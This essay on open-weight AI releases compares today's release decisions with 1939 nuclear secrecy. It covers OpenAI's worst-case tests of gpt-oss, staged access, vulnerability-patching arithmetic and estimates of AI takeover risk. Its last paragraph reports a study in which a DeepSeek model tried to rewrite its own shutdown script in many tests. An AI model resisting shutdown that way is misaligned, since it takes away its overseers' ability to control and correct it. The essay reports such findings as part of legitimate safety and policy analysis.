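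One company's refusal to withhold its weights can also change what the others consider acceptable. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models, and added at most a little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. These results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss. Under its new policy, DeepSeek also compares each of its models with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models.

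This is a sensible question for one company to ask, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. But when every company asks it, a single release raises the limit for all of them. Fermi made much the same argument in March 1939, saying that the French note had left no secret to keep. Even if each release is only 5 percent more capable than the last, the tenth is 63 percent more capable than the model that set the original standard.

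Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem. Before releasing its Inkling models in the summer of 2026, the American company compared them with existing open-weight models, but it did not treat a favorable comparison as sufficient. It also examined whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, had four outside organizations test the models, and tried to elicit their worst behavior through further training.

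### What defenders can do with a delay

Partial restraint may still be worthwhile if a delay of a few months is useful in itself. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

The history of the bomb gives this argument only modest support. Katja Grace concludes in her study of Szilard that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI, which published the study, cautions that nobody separately vetted its conclusions. The Allies were also slow to use the time they had, so a few more months of secrecy in 1939 would have done little for the American government. Ord writes that the American project spent three years under a badly run committee with few resources, and that the committee's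 chairman filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists.

Delay is easier to justify for software because defenders can start fixing vulnerabilities at once. If they fix 20 percent of the remaining dangerous vulnerabilities each month, they will have fixed 59 percent after four months and 77 percent after six and a half. At 5 percent a month, the figures are 19 and 28 percent. Four months of fast work would therefore fix about twice as many vulnerabilities as six and a half months of slow work, so a company that withholds a model should care at least as much about how quickly people install updates as about how long its lead lasts. A few months help less in biology, since new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders usually take longer to put in place.

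Thinking Machines Lab wants to use the time to release a model in stages. The first users might be vetted defenders or customers whose use the company can monitor. Others could train the model further on the company's computers without receiving the weights. The company would widen access when the evidence supported it, and a model that was too dangerous at first might become safe to release once defenses had improved. The company admits that the stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from a model that attackers no longer need. Based on the figures above, if the stages took a year, a rival's model would probably be on Hugging Face before they were finished.

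### The case for open weights

The July letter objects more broadly to treating weights like the secret of a bomb. It compares them to open-source software, which runs most of the internet and people can trust partly because anyone may inspect it. The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse what others do with them. But it argues that closed models can be stolen, misused or fail in ways that outsiders never see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and may not get them if a handful of companies decide who qualifies.

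The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Fission had peaceful uses too, so the comparison with the bomb is less misleading than the letter's argument might suggest. Joliot's team expected power stations before bombs, and published partly because it hoped for a nuclear power industry. The important difference is how soon secrecy deprives people of the benefits. The neutron count had no immediate industrial use in 1939, whereas thousands of businesses and researchers could use a capable model the day it was released. Withholding a model therefore does more immediate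 harm, and calls for stronger evidence of danger than Szilard had.

The letter argues against laws, though, and a company could agree with all of it and still withhold a particular model. Many signers do withhold models, including OpenAI and Google, which keep their best ones closed. Of the companies behind the five largest developers, only Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." The two sides agree about most models but differ over which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify withholding one, and the letter names none.

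### How dangerous is too dangerous

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post from the time of Claude Opus 4, guesses that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of this comes from an added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed around 30 million. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 a year, so the 100,000 figure requires a chance of about a third of a percent, or worse pandemics.

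The post concludes that such releases might still do more good than harm. It puts the chance that AI will take control from humans at roughly 30 percent, and expected deaths from this and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how to prevent a takeover, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so lowering that risk by one part in 16,000 would offset a year's 100,000 deaths. Someone who expected AI to kill only 800,000 people would need open weights to remove an eighth of the danger, which is hard to believe. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate of takeover risk. A commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with small ones, which companies could release while withholding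 the dangerous ones.

The post doesn't recommend such releases. It calls them "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial body makes the decision. It also says open weights will probably do net harm once models can speed up AI research by about half or survive and copy themselves without human help.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually but advises people worried about AI not to fight them yet. It argues that politicians rarely act before a disaster and often overreact after a small one, so the first serious AI-assisted crime will probably lead to a ban without anyone spending political capital on it now. The earlier cases fit this view of politics fairly well. American physicists accepted secrecy as France was falling, and the US government wrote its rules on flu experiments after receiving two alarming manuscripts.

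The historical cases fit the proposed remedy less well, because a ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Waiting to impose a ban is safe only if the first harmful model does limited damage and the much worse one comes later. According to the essay, this is likely because AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, although biological attacks may be too rare to provide a warning. If such attacks are attempted once every five years on average and AI takes a year to get from the first level of effectiveness to the second, there is an 82 percent chance that nobody attempts one during that year. Hacking is common enough to give plenty of warning, but not necessarily about biological attacks.

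### Which of the old remedies would work

A company can easily do the equivalent of filing Szilard's dated manuscripts by publishing a fingerprint of its weights or having outsiders confirm its model's scores. But companies release weights to win customers, and neither step does that.

Sharing results only with trusted colleagues works better for weights than it did for papers. A reader of Szilard's manuscript could remember what it said, and officials could not find a safe way to send out the flu manuscripts. Defenders who use a model through an API can pass on only its answers, and the company can cut them off at any time. API access could also provide some of what people want from open weights. According to the post on bioweapons, its case for release would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. API access would not satisfy a business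 that wants to own its model, or a researcher who needs to experiment without the developer watching.

Breit also promised authors that their papers would be published eventually, and Thinking Machines Lab similarly plans to reconsider models it withholds. Such a promise is worth less to an AI company because a year-old model has lost most of its customers to newer ones, while Seaborg's plutonium letter still reported a great discovery after being withheld for five years.

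Breit himself is the hardest part to replace. He was a well-known scientist backed by a national academy, and editors were willing to trust him with unpublished work. Within China, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have come closest to filling that role. They wrote a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, and DeepSeek's new policy refers to the framework's list of dangers that no model should pose. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that one of the company's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them. A convenor for weights would need that kind of access to unreleased models in both countries, whereas Breit never had to ask a German editor for a manuscript.
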